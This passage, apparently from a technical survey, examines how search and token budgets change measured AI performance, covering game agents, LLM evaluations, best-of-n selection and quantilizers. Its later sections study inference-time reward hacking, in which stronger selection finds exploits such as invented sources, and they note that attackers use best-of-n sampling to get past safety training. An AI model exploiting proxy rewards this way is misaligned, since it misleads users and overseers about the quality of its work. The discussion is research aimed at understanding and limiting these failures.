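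Another agent, Self-AIXI, avoids exhaustive search. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI keeps a mixture of policies, weighted by how well each one predicts the agent's own actions, and uses these predictions to improve its value estimates. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that a version with some random exploration eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value. Their proof doesn't need the strong assumptions of an earlier one.

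Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, predicts its discounted reward over the next $H$ steps directly from the history and a possible action, without a model of the environment. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with probability $\tau$ it acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, suitable settings eventually keep the agent's value within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve this for every $\varepsilon$ below 1/4.

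Unlike Theorem 3, this result applies to an agent with a fixed horizon and forced exploration. But it sets no limit on computation or learning time. It also assumes that the agent's candidate predictors include the correct one for its future rewards. Those rewards depend on the agent's policy, which depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that no computer could fully reproduce.

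AIQI can also fail when it learns from another agent's history. Suppose each episode has three steps. Choosing action 1 at every step earns 1, starting with action 1 but then switching earns 0, and starting with any other action earns 0.3. If the other agent completed the sequence in 15% of the episodes it began with action 1, AIQI predicts a reward of 0.15 for that action, ignoring discounting, and chooses a different one. An agent with an accurate model of the environment could plan the full sequence and earn 1.

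Kim and Lee also built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, and compared it experimentally with MC-AIXI. AIQI doesn't run simulations, so a budget measured in simulations per action can't apply to both agents. Comparing them on equal budgets would require a unit that does, such as context-tree updates or seconds on the same machine.

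## Trained agents: one model, a different policy at each budget

MC-AIXI learned a model of its environment, but its search relied on random rollouts. Many later agents also train a neural network to suggest actions and estimate values. The network is already a policy because it can choose an action without any search, and each amount of search at decision time can produce a different policy. A trained model's reported performance is the performance of one of these policies.

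### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

AlphaGo Zero is a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. For any position, its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs. The value estimate replaces the rollout at each new position, and the move probabilities $P(s,a)$ guide the selection phase. The program follows the move with the highest

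$$\bar Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n(s)}}{1+n(s,a)},$$

where $\bar Q$, $n$ and $c$ have the same meaning as in UCT. When the search ends, it favours the moves with the most visits.

Suppose a position has two moves. The network gives move A a probability of 0.9 and move B a probability of 0.1, and its value estimates are always 0.5 after A and 0.6 after B. If $c = 1$ and untried moves start with an average of 0, the program first tries B on simulation 42, and B has more visits than A only after about 250 simulations. A program that plays the most visited move therefore chooses A with 100 simulations and B with 1,000, using the same network.

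Silver and colleagues rated the fully trained AlphaGo Zero in a tournament with 5 seconds per move. They used the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search, and its network alone, always playing its most probable move, scored 3,055. By the standard Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program, although nobody can measure such a small chance precisely.

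Without search, the network was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan (rated 3,144), the earlier version that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, it was far stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. If someone calls the network superhuman, we need to know whether they mean the policy with search or the one without it.

A time limit doesn't determine the number of simulations either. In an earlier training run, a network with 20 blocks of layers completed 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, a rate of about 20,000 in 5 seconds. The network in the tournament had 40 blocks, so it probably completed fewer.

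AlphaGo Zero also used search to train its network. It chose moves with search in games against itself, and training shifted the network's move probabilities towards the search's visit counts and its value estimates towards the games' winners. The network can therefore learn to make choices that previously required search.

### Where MuZero benefits from search

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which combines this kind of search with a model it learns. The model predicts only what the search uses, such as rewards and values, and not what the agent will see.

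*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measures how much each use of search contributes to MuZero's performance on eight tasks, including two Atari games, three simulated control tasks, the box-moving puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. The agent ran 10 to 150 simulations per action, depending on the task. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full agent.

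| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (only one step of lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| To calculate training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both purposes and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

An agent that used search only during training therefore kept about 90% of the full score. Results varied widely around the median, and only 9×9 Go and Acrobot (a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum) benefited strongly from search in the final test.

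Giving the agent more search than it had in training sometimes made it worse. With 625 simulations per action, its median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with its usual budget. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned model may have built up over longer imagined futures. When they replaced the model with an exact simulator, extra simulations raised the median by about 2 points.

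Even with an exact simulator, performance collapsed with any amount of search when tree search was replaced with breadth-first search, which tries every action whether or not the network recommends it. The likely reason is that breadth-first search relies on the network's value estimates for actions it rarely takes, and those estimates are poor. Ordinary MuZero mostly avoids such actions because the network's probabilities steer its search towards other actions.

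In *Muesli*, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) matched MuZero's Atari results with an agent that learns a model in training but acts directly from its network. It uses much less compute per decision than MuZero, so agents with equal scores can have different compute budgets.

### When a small search is worse than none

Go on a full-size board has 362 possible actions, so an agent with two simulations can try at most two of them. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) shows that a seemingly sensible way to use two simulations can be worse than not searching.

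In the paper's example, three actions have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without search, the agent gets 0.2 on average. If it evaluates the two most probable actions and takes the better one, it always gets 0 because it never tries the third.

Their planner, Gumbel MuZero, selects its candidates at random. With $n$ simulations and exact values, it works as follows.

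1. For each action, add a random number to the logarithm of the network's probability. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which gives the method its name.
2. Keep the $n$ actions with the highest totals. This is the same as drawing $n$ different actions from the network's policy.
3. Use one simulation to find the value of each candidate.
4. Add a bonus to each total that increases with the action's value, and take the action with the highest result.

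The action with the highest total in step 2 is a sample from the network's own policy. Step 4 can replace this action only with one that is at least as good, so on average the agent does at least as well as the network alone. In the example, the third action is among the two candidates about 49% of the time, so the agent's average reward is between 0.2 and 0.49, depending on the size of the bonus.

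This guarantee holds for any number of simulations, but the only policy in its comparison class is the network's own. It also requires the action values to be correct. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which uses the same search for continuous actions, lists reliable value estimates as one of the conditions. Breadth-first search collapsed in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that these estimates can be very unreliable.

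If the values are noisy, the planner needs to try each candidate several times. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, it runs four rounds of 50 simulations and drops the worse half of the candidates after each round. Each candidate gets about 3 simulations in the first round, and the two left in the final round get 25 each.

Danihelka and colleagues report that the new planner matched the best results in Go, chess and Atari and, when planning with few simulations, did significantly better than earlier methods. On 9×9 Go, they trained agents with as few as 2 simulations per move but rated all of them with 800, so the "2-simulation" agent's rating is for a policy that uses 800 simulations per move.

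### Exchanging training compute for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search can be replaced with additional training. The experiments used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them relative to perfect play.

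With a search of 64 nodes per move, each tenfold increase in training compute raised an agent's rating by about 500 Elo points, until play was nearly perfect. An agent with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games. Jones points out that the win rate would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the player with the highest number won.

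Jones then tested some of the 9×9 snapshots with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. With ten times the training compute, an agent could reach the same rating with about one fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one node. An agent that searches 225 nodes per move therefore plays about as well as one with 100 times the training compute that searches only one node. We can infer little about an agent's strength from its search limit unless we also know how much training it had.

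The more heavily trained of the two agents uses less total compute only if it makes enough decisions. Let $T$ be the training compute and $S$ the total search compute over the agent's lifetime. Training ten times as much changes the total from $T + S$ to $10T + S/15$, which is lower if $S$ is more than about 9.6 times $T$.

Later work supports some of these findings. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to Jones's results for different search sizes and accurately predicted results left out of the fit. The exchange rate of 10 to 15 comes from Hex on one board size, and these results provide no evidence that it applies to other tasks.

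### Counting the budget in tokens

Language model agents write out their reasoning, use tools such as a code interpreter, read the results and continue. They usually don't build a search tree. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning to complete tasks. Every token an agent reads or writes takes computation, so its compute budget is usually a token budget.

Some token limits count only the tokens an agent writes, while others also count the tokens it reads. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens on each of 100 turns and, before each turn, rereads everything it has written. It writes 100,000 tokens but reads about 5 million. A limit of 1 million output tokens would allow this run, while a limit of 1 million total tokens would stop it less than halfway through.

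McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count every token the tested model reads and writes, including its reasoning, but not those of other models that grade its answers. They had to convert published limits for the same tests, which were given in output tokens, turns or hours, before they could compare budgets.

An agent can use its tokens serially, in one long attempt, or in parallel, in several independent attempts. Let $p(b)$ be the probability that an attempt with $b$ tokens succeeds. If we divide a total budget $B$ equally between $k$ attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is

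$$1 - \bigl(1 - p(B/k)\bigr)^k.$$

Suppose one attempt with a million tokens succeeds 20% of the time and one with 100,000 tokens succeeds 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, at least one of ten short attempts succeeds about 40% of the time, twice as often as one long attempt. On a task that needs at least 300,000 tokens, however, all ten short attempts fail.

This formula counts a success even if nobody knows which attempt was correct. A user with ten answers needs a way to choose among them, such as a set of software tests. Picking the answer that scores best on an imperfect measure can make the outcome worse.

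### Agents that adapt to a stated budget

An outside program can stop an agent when its tokens run out. Some developers also tell the agent its budget so it can plan accordingly. The agent's policy then depends on the trained network, the limit the program enforces and the limit the agent was told.

Telling an agent its budget isn't enough to make it use that budget well. Lamb and colleagues tested two versions of the language model Qwen3.5, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and told them their total and remaining budgets at every turn. The agents had to complete everyday requests by writing code that operates simulated apps. Without further training, the smaller model completed 19% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the larger one completed 37%. The larger model also exceeded its budget in more than half of the episodes when that budget was set in tokens.

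Lamb and colleagues then trained the models with budgets of different sizes and compared several reward schemes. One simple scheme gives a reward of 1 for success within budget and 0 otherwise. Compared with training on task success alone, the stronger schemes raised both the success rate and the share of episodes that stayed within budget. The improvements held for step and tool-call budgets that the agents hadn't seen in training.

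Several of the trained agents made fewer tool calls per step when they had a larger budget, around 1.9 with 10 steps and about 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. An agent trained only on task success made about one call per step whatever its budget.

The choice of reward affects the result too. A penalty of −1 for any overspending generally produced the agents that stayed within budget most often, but their success rate averaged 6.0 percentage points below the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 for the simple scheme. Agents whose training episodes were stopped at the limit did worse still, averaging 7.6 points below the best. Lamb and colleagues suggest that agents learn from episodes that exceed the budget, even if those episodes earn nothing.

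Most earlier work of this kind concerned a single answer. BudgetThinker, a 2025 method, inserts special tokens into the model's text to show how much budget remains. Lamb and colleagues describe another study from that year in which allowing a search agent more tool calls didn't by itself improve its results. Reporting the remaining budget helped large models when they also had strategies for planning and checking their work.

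### The AI Security Institute's study

In a study published in June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues tested in detail how token budgets change measured performance. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. They ran 12 models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between April 2025 and April 2026 on seven benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

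Six of the models were tested on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made five independent runs of every task without feedback and five with feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct. On HealthBench, whose tasks have no single correct answer, the feedback was a score.

The other two benchmarks test hacking. Ten models attempted 71 short tasks that require breaking into a system and finding a hidden piece of text. Five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps. These runs came from earlier work, which also used five runs per task but always included feedback.

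The models could submit up to 999 answers per run. When a run exceeded 130,000 tokens, the model replaced earlier text with a summary, so the run could continue past the model's context window. A second language model ended the run if three consecutive answers were essentially the same.

The table gives results for the five main benchmarks, averaged over the models. The gain is the increase in score from the usual budget (or the top of its range) to the largest budget in the study. The last two columns compare one run that uses the largest budget with ten runs that split it.

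| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain (percentage points) | Success with one run | Success with ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63% | 65% |
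| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42% | 61% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50% | 78% |

The gains in mathematics and expert knowledge varied between models, with a spread of more than 10 points around each average. The FrontierMath result is also based on only 12 tasks, so each task is worth about 8 points.

The gains in software engineering look small partly because the usual budgets were already large. TerminalBench's largest budget was only 1.4 times the top of the usual range, and a gain of 1.3 points over that interval corresponds to about 9 points for a tenfold increase in budget. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

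Even so, ten runs on HealthBench did much better than one. For this comparison, McFadyen and colleagues counted a medical answer as a success if it scored above 0.38, and ten runs give the model more chances to exceed that score. Parallel runs began to help at about 23,000 total tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at several million on the other three benchmarks. Those three involve working in a computer environment, where a run that is too short may accomplish nothing.

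Newer models benefited less from parallel runs. On FrontierMath, the three newest did slightly better with one long run than with ten short ones. Two agents with the same token budget can therefore rank differently depending on how the test divides that budget among runs.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where attempts after the first answer added 25 points to the success rate with feedback and 9 points without it. A deployed agent may have similar feedback if it can run software tests or check a formal proof, but it usually won't if it answers an open-ended question.

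McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models solved more tasks than older ones and solved them more reliably, but reductions in the number of tokens per solved task were less consistent. Testing every model with the same small budget can therefore hide part of the progress between generations.

All of these results come from one simple agent design. A design that let the model branch, check partial solutions or combine parallel and serial work might reach higher scores with the same number of tokens.

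### Longer tasks and faster apparent progress

In AISI's July 2026 post *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some of these took up to 50 million. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also compared the tokens each task required with the time a skilled person would need. It used the successful run with the fewest tokens for each hacking task and for software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. The number of tokens grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, although individual tasks varied widely.

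This affects the time horizon, a common measure of progress. A model's 80% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates that the strongest models' 80% horizon on hacking tasks rises from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. If tokens were the only limit, 20 times the budget should allow tasks at least 20 times as long. The horizon grew only sevenfold, so the models probably failed for other reasons too.

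The budget also changes how fast progress appears to be, even with the same models and tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month figure also held for that year, the larger budget would give a doubling time of about 2.9 months.

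### Reading a capability curve

A capability curve plots measured performance against the compute budget. Any single-number summary of it leaves something out. Suppose agent A completes 50% of its tasks with 1 million tokens, 52% with 10 million and 52% with 100 million, while agent B completes 40%, 60% and 80% at the same budgets. We could summarise these curves in several ways.

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
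|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget of 1 million tokens | 50% | 40% |
| Score at the plateau, where the curve levels off | 52% | no plateau in the tested range |
| Budget needed to reach 50% | 1 million | about 3 million |
| Returns: gain from the last tenfold increase | 0 points | 20 points |

Agent A is better according to the first and third measures, and B is better if the budget is 100 million tokens. A single score is enough if the curve is flat over all the budgets that matter, or if the deployed agent has exactly the tested budget and works under the same conditions.

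If the curve is still rising at the largest tested budget, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Agent B's 40% is weak evidence of what someone with 100 million tokens could achieve. This matters especially when the score is meant to show that a model can't do something dangerous.

A curve can flatten before the model reaches its limit, for example because the test caps the number of turns or handles long texts badly. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, at least 92% of the unsolved runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model repeated its answer, not because it ran out of tokens. A different agent design might have used the remaining tokens better.

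The scoring method can also hide harm from extra computation. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct answer submitted during a run, so their curves can never fall, even if the model later changes a correct answer to a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

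Researchers can measure the curve by running the agent separately at each budget or by reading every point from a single long run. The results may differ if the agent knows its budget. Suppose it can use a quick method that succeeds half the time within 1 million tokens, or a careful method that succeeds 80% of the time but takes 5 million. An agent that expects 5 million tokens chooses the careful method and has no result after the first million. This run would give a score of 0% at 1 million tokens, although the same agent would have scored 50% if it had known about the smaller limit.

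Users can also afford larger budgets as the price per token falls. A test with 2.5 million tokens may match what most users can afford this year but underestimate what they can do with the same model next year.

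## When more search makes the outcome worse: imperfect rewards

An agent with a larger compute budget usually gets a higher score, but that score is often only a proxy for what the designers want. Where the two differ, a more thorough search is more likely to find options that score well but turn out badly.

Planning errors are a different problem from imperfect rewards. In lookahead pathology, or when an agent plans too far ahead with a poor model, extra search makes the agent worse at maximising its own reward. When the reward is an imperfect proxy, extra search can make the agent better at maximising it while the true outcome gets worse. We can distinguish the two problems by measuring the proxy reward and the true outcome as the search budget grows. If the proxy reward rises while the true outcome falls, a better planner would make the true outcome even worse. A claim that the agent is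 near-optimal is then no reason to use it, because the claim is about the proxy.

### Best-of-n selection

A reward model is a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The simplest way to use one is best-of-n selection:

1. Draw $n$ independent answers from the base policy, which is the language model without any selection.
2. Calculate the proxy reward of each answer with the reward model.
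3. Return the answer with the highest proxy reward.

Suppose the true values of ordinary answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy reward of an ordinary answer equals its true value. One answer in 1,000 is an exploit, such as one that cites convincing but invented sources. An exploit has a proxy reward of 2 and a true value of 0.

| Samples $n$ | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
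|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The true value of the agent's answer peaks at 31 samples. Beyond about 690, the agent does worse than if it picked an answer at random. With 10,000 samples, its answer is almost optimal under the proxy but has almost no true value.

### How far selection moves the policy

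Researchers often measure the strength of selection by how far it moves the policy $\pi$ from the base policy $\pi_0$. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For best-of-n, let $u$ be the share of the base policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. Under the base policy, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, so selection makes an answer at rank $u$ exactly $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely. The average logarithm of this ratio is

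$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 0.64 nats for 4 samples, 3.2 for 64 and 5.9 for 1,000.

The formula is exact only if no two samples ever tie, and drawing the same answer twice counts as a tie. Otherwise it is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If only two answers are possible and they are equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. For long texts the error is usually negligible. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the formula is off by less than 0.002 nats at 1,000 samples.

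### The rise and fall in real language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as selection gets stronger. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgments, which are expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

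With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, they fitted the gold reward under best-of-n with the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so there is no single safe number of samples. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold reward peaks at 4 nats, or about 147 samples, and selection has lost its entire benefit by 16 nats. In the experiments, $\beta$ decreased smoothly as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues chose the curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

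A base policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

One question in the paper is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, a small proxy selected "A sponge". With 100, it selected an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy reward but a negative gold score. With 30,000, it selected a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge. The gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions.

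Gao and colleagues also optimised the language model with reinforcement learning, where the curve $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ fitted better. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to improve the gold reward and to overshoot its peak, so the same limit in nats restricts the two methods to different degrees. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

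Random error in the proxy doesn't necessarily make the true value fall. If the true value and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any increase in the proxy reward is real, no matter how strong the selection. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true value mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

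The gold model is itself a proxy for people, so the experiments measure the gap between two reward models, not any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want.

### Choosing when to stop

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to selection at decision time. Inference-time reward hacking occurs when, beyond some setting of the selection method, the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the divergence continue to rise. Under their assumptions, the true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. They use this to look for the best setting and study two alternatives to best-of-n:

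- *Soft best-of-n* draws $n$ answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the answer's proxy reward. A small $\lambda$ makes the choice nearly random, and a large one makes it nearly the same as best-of-n.
- *Best-of-Poisson* first draws the number of samples at random, with an average of $\mu + 1$, and then returns the best one. If proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy reward.

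The HedgeTune algorithm chooses $n$, $\lambda$ or $\mu$ using examples with both proxy and true rewards. In the paper's experiments, the tuned methods gave a better tradeoff between true reward and divergence than ordinary best-of-$n$.

These methods reduce the problem but do not remove it. If three candidates have proxy rewards of 0.8, 0.9 and 2, and the third is an exploit, soft best-of-n with $\lambda = 1$ still returns the exploit 61% of the time. HedgeTune also needs true rewards, which are often unavailable where a proxy is most needed. A setting that works for one set of questions may also be wrong for another.

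A more accurate reward model allows selection from more samples. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them* (2025) derives a case in which best-of-n falls short of the best policy by at least about $0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error and $n$ is the number of samples. For an error of 0.01, this minimum shortfall is about 0.013 at 64 samples and 0.17 at 10,000.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward is at most

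$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the divergence budget in nats, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more selection can't raise this limit. If $p = 0.01$, this happens at about 2.6 nats (34 samples) with 600 comparisons, and at about 8.7 nats (16,000 samples) with 300,000.

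They tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons $M$ increased from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but under both forms the benefit of extra data grows slowly.

In their theory, extra search would be harmless if the proxy reward equaled the expected true reward given all the data, because any policy with a higher average proxy reward would then have a higher expected true reward too. Such a proxy would give an exploit a low score because it would account for the chance that the answer is bad. The measured declines show that real reward models don't have this property.

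### When longer reasoning hurts without a proxy

More computation can also make a model do worse even when no reward model ranks its answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by some irrelevant probability statements, and must then say how many fruits it has, which is always 2.

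Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% when researchers asked it to reason for longer. The models' reasoning moved from irrelevant details to the simple answer and then back to the details. When researchers didn't specify a reasoning length, DeepSeek R1's longest attempts at questions with five distractors were right about 30% of the time, compared with 70% for its shortest. This comparison is weaker evidence that length causes errors, since an attempt may become long because it has already gone wrong.

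The effect depends on the task and the model. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with longer reasoning when the distractors were pieces of Python code, and Opus 4 improved on logic puzzles when asked to think longer. Accuracy did not decline on standard arithmetic tests. In a task about predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to rely on misleading features, but a few worked examples largely corrected this.

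None of these models was searching for the answer with the highest proxy reward, so a better reward model at decision time wouldn't directly address the cause. Training may have taught them bad reasoning habits, and different training can help. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that rewarding the quality of the reasoning process reversed the decline in a model that answers questions about audio. The model's accuracy peaked at 77.1% with 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

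### What a limit on samples guarantees

Best-of-n can return a harmful answer only if at least one of the $n$ samples is harmful. If the base policy produces such answers with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{best-of-}n \text{ returns a harmful answer}) \le 1-(1-p)^n \le np.$$

If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million samples, best-of-64 returns a harmful answer with probability below 6.4 in 100,000. This bound holds for any reward model, even one that gives harmful answers the highest scores. It also holds for soft best-of-n, which returns one of the same $n$ samples, and for best-of-Poisson if we replace $n$ with the average number of samples.

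A limit on divergence gives a much weaker guarantee. Best-of-64 has a divergence of at most 3.2 nats from the base policy, but some other policies within that limit cause the one-in-a-million harm about 27% of the time. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a policy makes one terrible outcome vastly more likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a related result for reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are relatively common, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no more useful than the base policy.

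### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer directly limits how much more likely any outcome can become. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, illustrates the need for such a limit with an agent that must make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks the base policy's outcomes by the proxy and draws at random from the top fraction $q$, so no outcome becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base policy. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a precise definition, which assigns probability to tied outcomes in proportion to the base policy.

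With $q = 1/64$, the quantilizer has the same cap as best-of-64: neither makes any outcome more than 64 times as likely as it is under the base policy. On average, the quantilizer's outcomes rank above 99.2% of the base policy's outcomes, compared with 98.5% for best-of-64. No other policy with this cap has a higher average rank, because the quantilizer already gives the top outcomes as much probability as the cap allows. This optimality claim is deliberately restricted to policies that meet the cap.

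An agent can approximate this quantilizer by drawing 6,400 samples and picking one at random from the 100 with the highest proxy rewards. This method uses 100 times as many samples as best-of-64 but has the same factor of 64 in its guarantee. Anyone who reports the number of samples therefore has to report the selection rule too.

Choosing at random also helps when the observed reward is false in some states. Suppose 100 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9, but 10 of them are corrupt and have a true reward of 0. An agent that maximises observed reward may settle in a corrupt state and get no true reward. An agent that chooses among the 100 at random gets an average true reward of at least 0.81. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses this reasoning to bound how much true reward a quantilising agent can lose.

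### Where the guarantee runs out

To use the factor-$n$ bound, we need to know the base rate of harmful samples. If the true rate is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, the limit for 64 samples rises from 0.0064% to 6.4%. To establish a rate below one in a million with 95% confidence, we would need about 3 million independent samples without a harmful one. Those samples would also have to come from situations like the ones the agent will face, including any that attackers create.

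The base policy must already be safe enough. If 1% of its answers are harmful, best-of-64 can return a harmful answer up to 47% of the time. A quantilizer has the same limitation, since it only limits how much worse outcomes can get than under the base policy.

We also have to count all the samples the agent draws over its life. If it draws 64 samples for each of 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one such one-in-a-million harm is at most 6.4%. Beirami and colleagues note that attackers also use best-of-n to get around a model's safety training. Someone who draws a million samples has a 63% chance of finding a one-in-a-million answer.

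Selecting at each step is even riskier when harm requires several steps. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps and the base policy takes each one 10% of the time, so it completes the plan once in 100,000 attempts. If the agent draws 64 complete plans and picks one, the probability of harm is at most 0.064%. If it instead draws 64 candidates at every step and the proxy always scores the harmful one highest, it completes the plan 99% of the time.

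Training can multiply the factor too. Developers sometimes train a model to imitate best-of-n answers, as Meta did with Llama 2. If the new model imitates best-of-64 perfectly and then uses best-of-64, the factor relative to the original model is $64^2$, or 4,096. The bound doesn't cover a search that constructs new options instead of choosing among samples from the base policy.

### Is a weaker search safer?

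The factor-$n$ bound describes the worst case, in which harmful answers get the highest scores. Drawing fewer samples is safer in that case, but drawing more is safer if harmful answers get the lowest scores. The following table shows how often best-of-$n$ returns a harmful answer when 1% of the base policy's answers are harmful.

| How the proxy scores harmful answers | $n=1$ | $n=4$ | $n=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
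| Always highest | 1% | 3.9% | 47% |
| No relation to harm | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Always lowest | 1% | 0.000001% | practically 0% |

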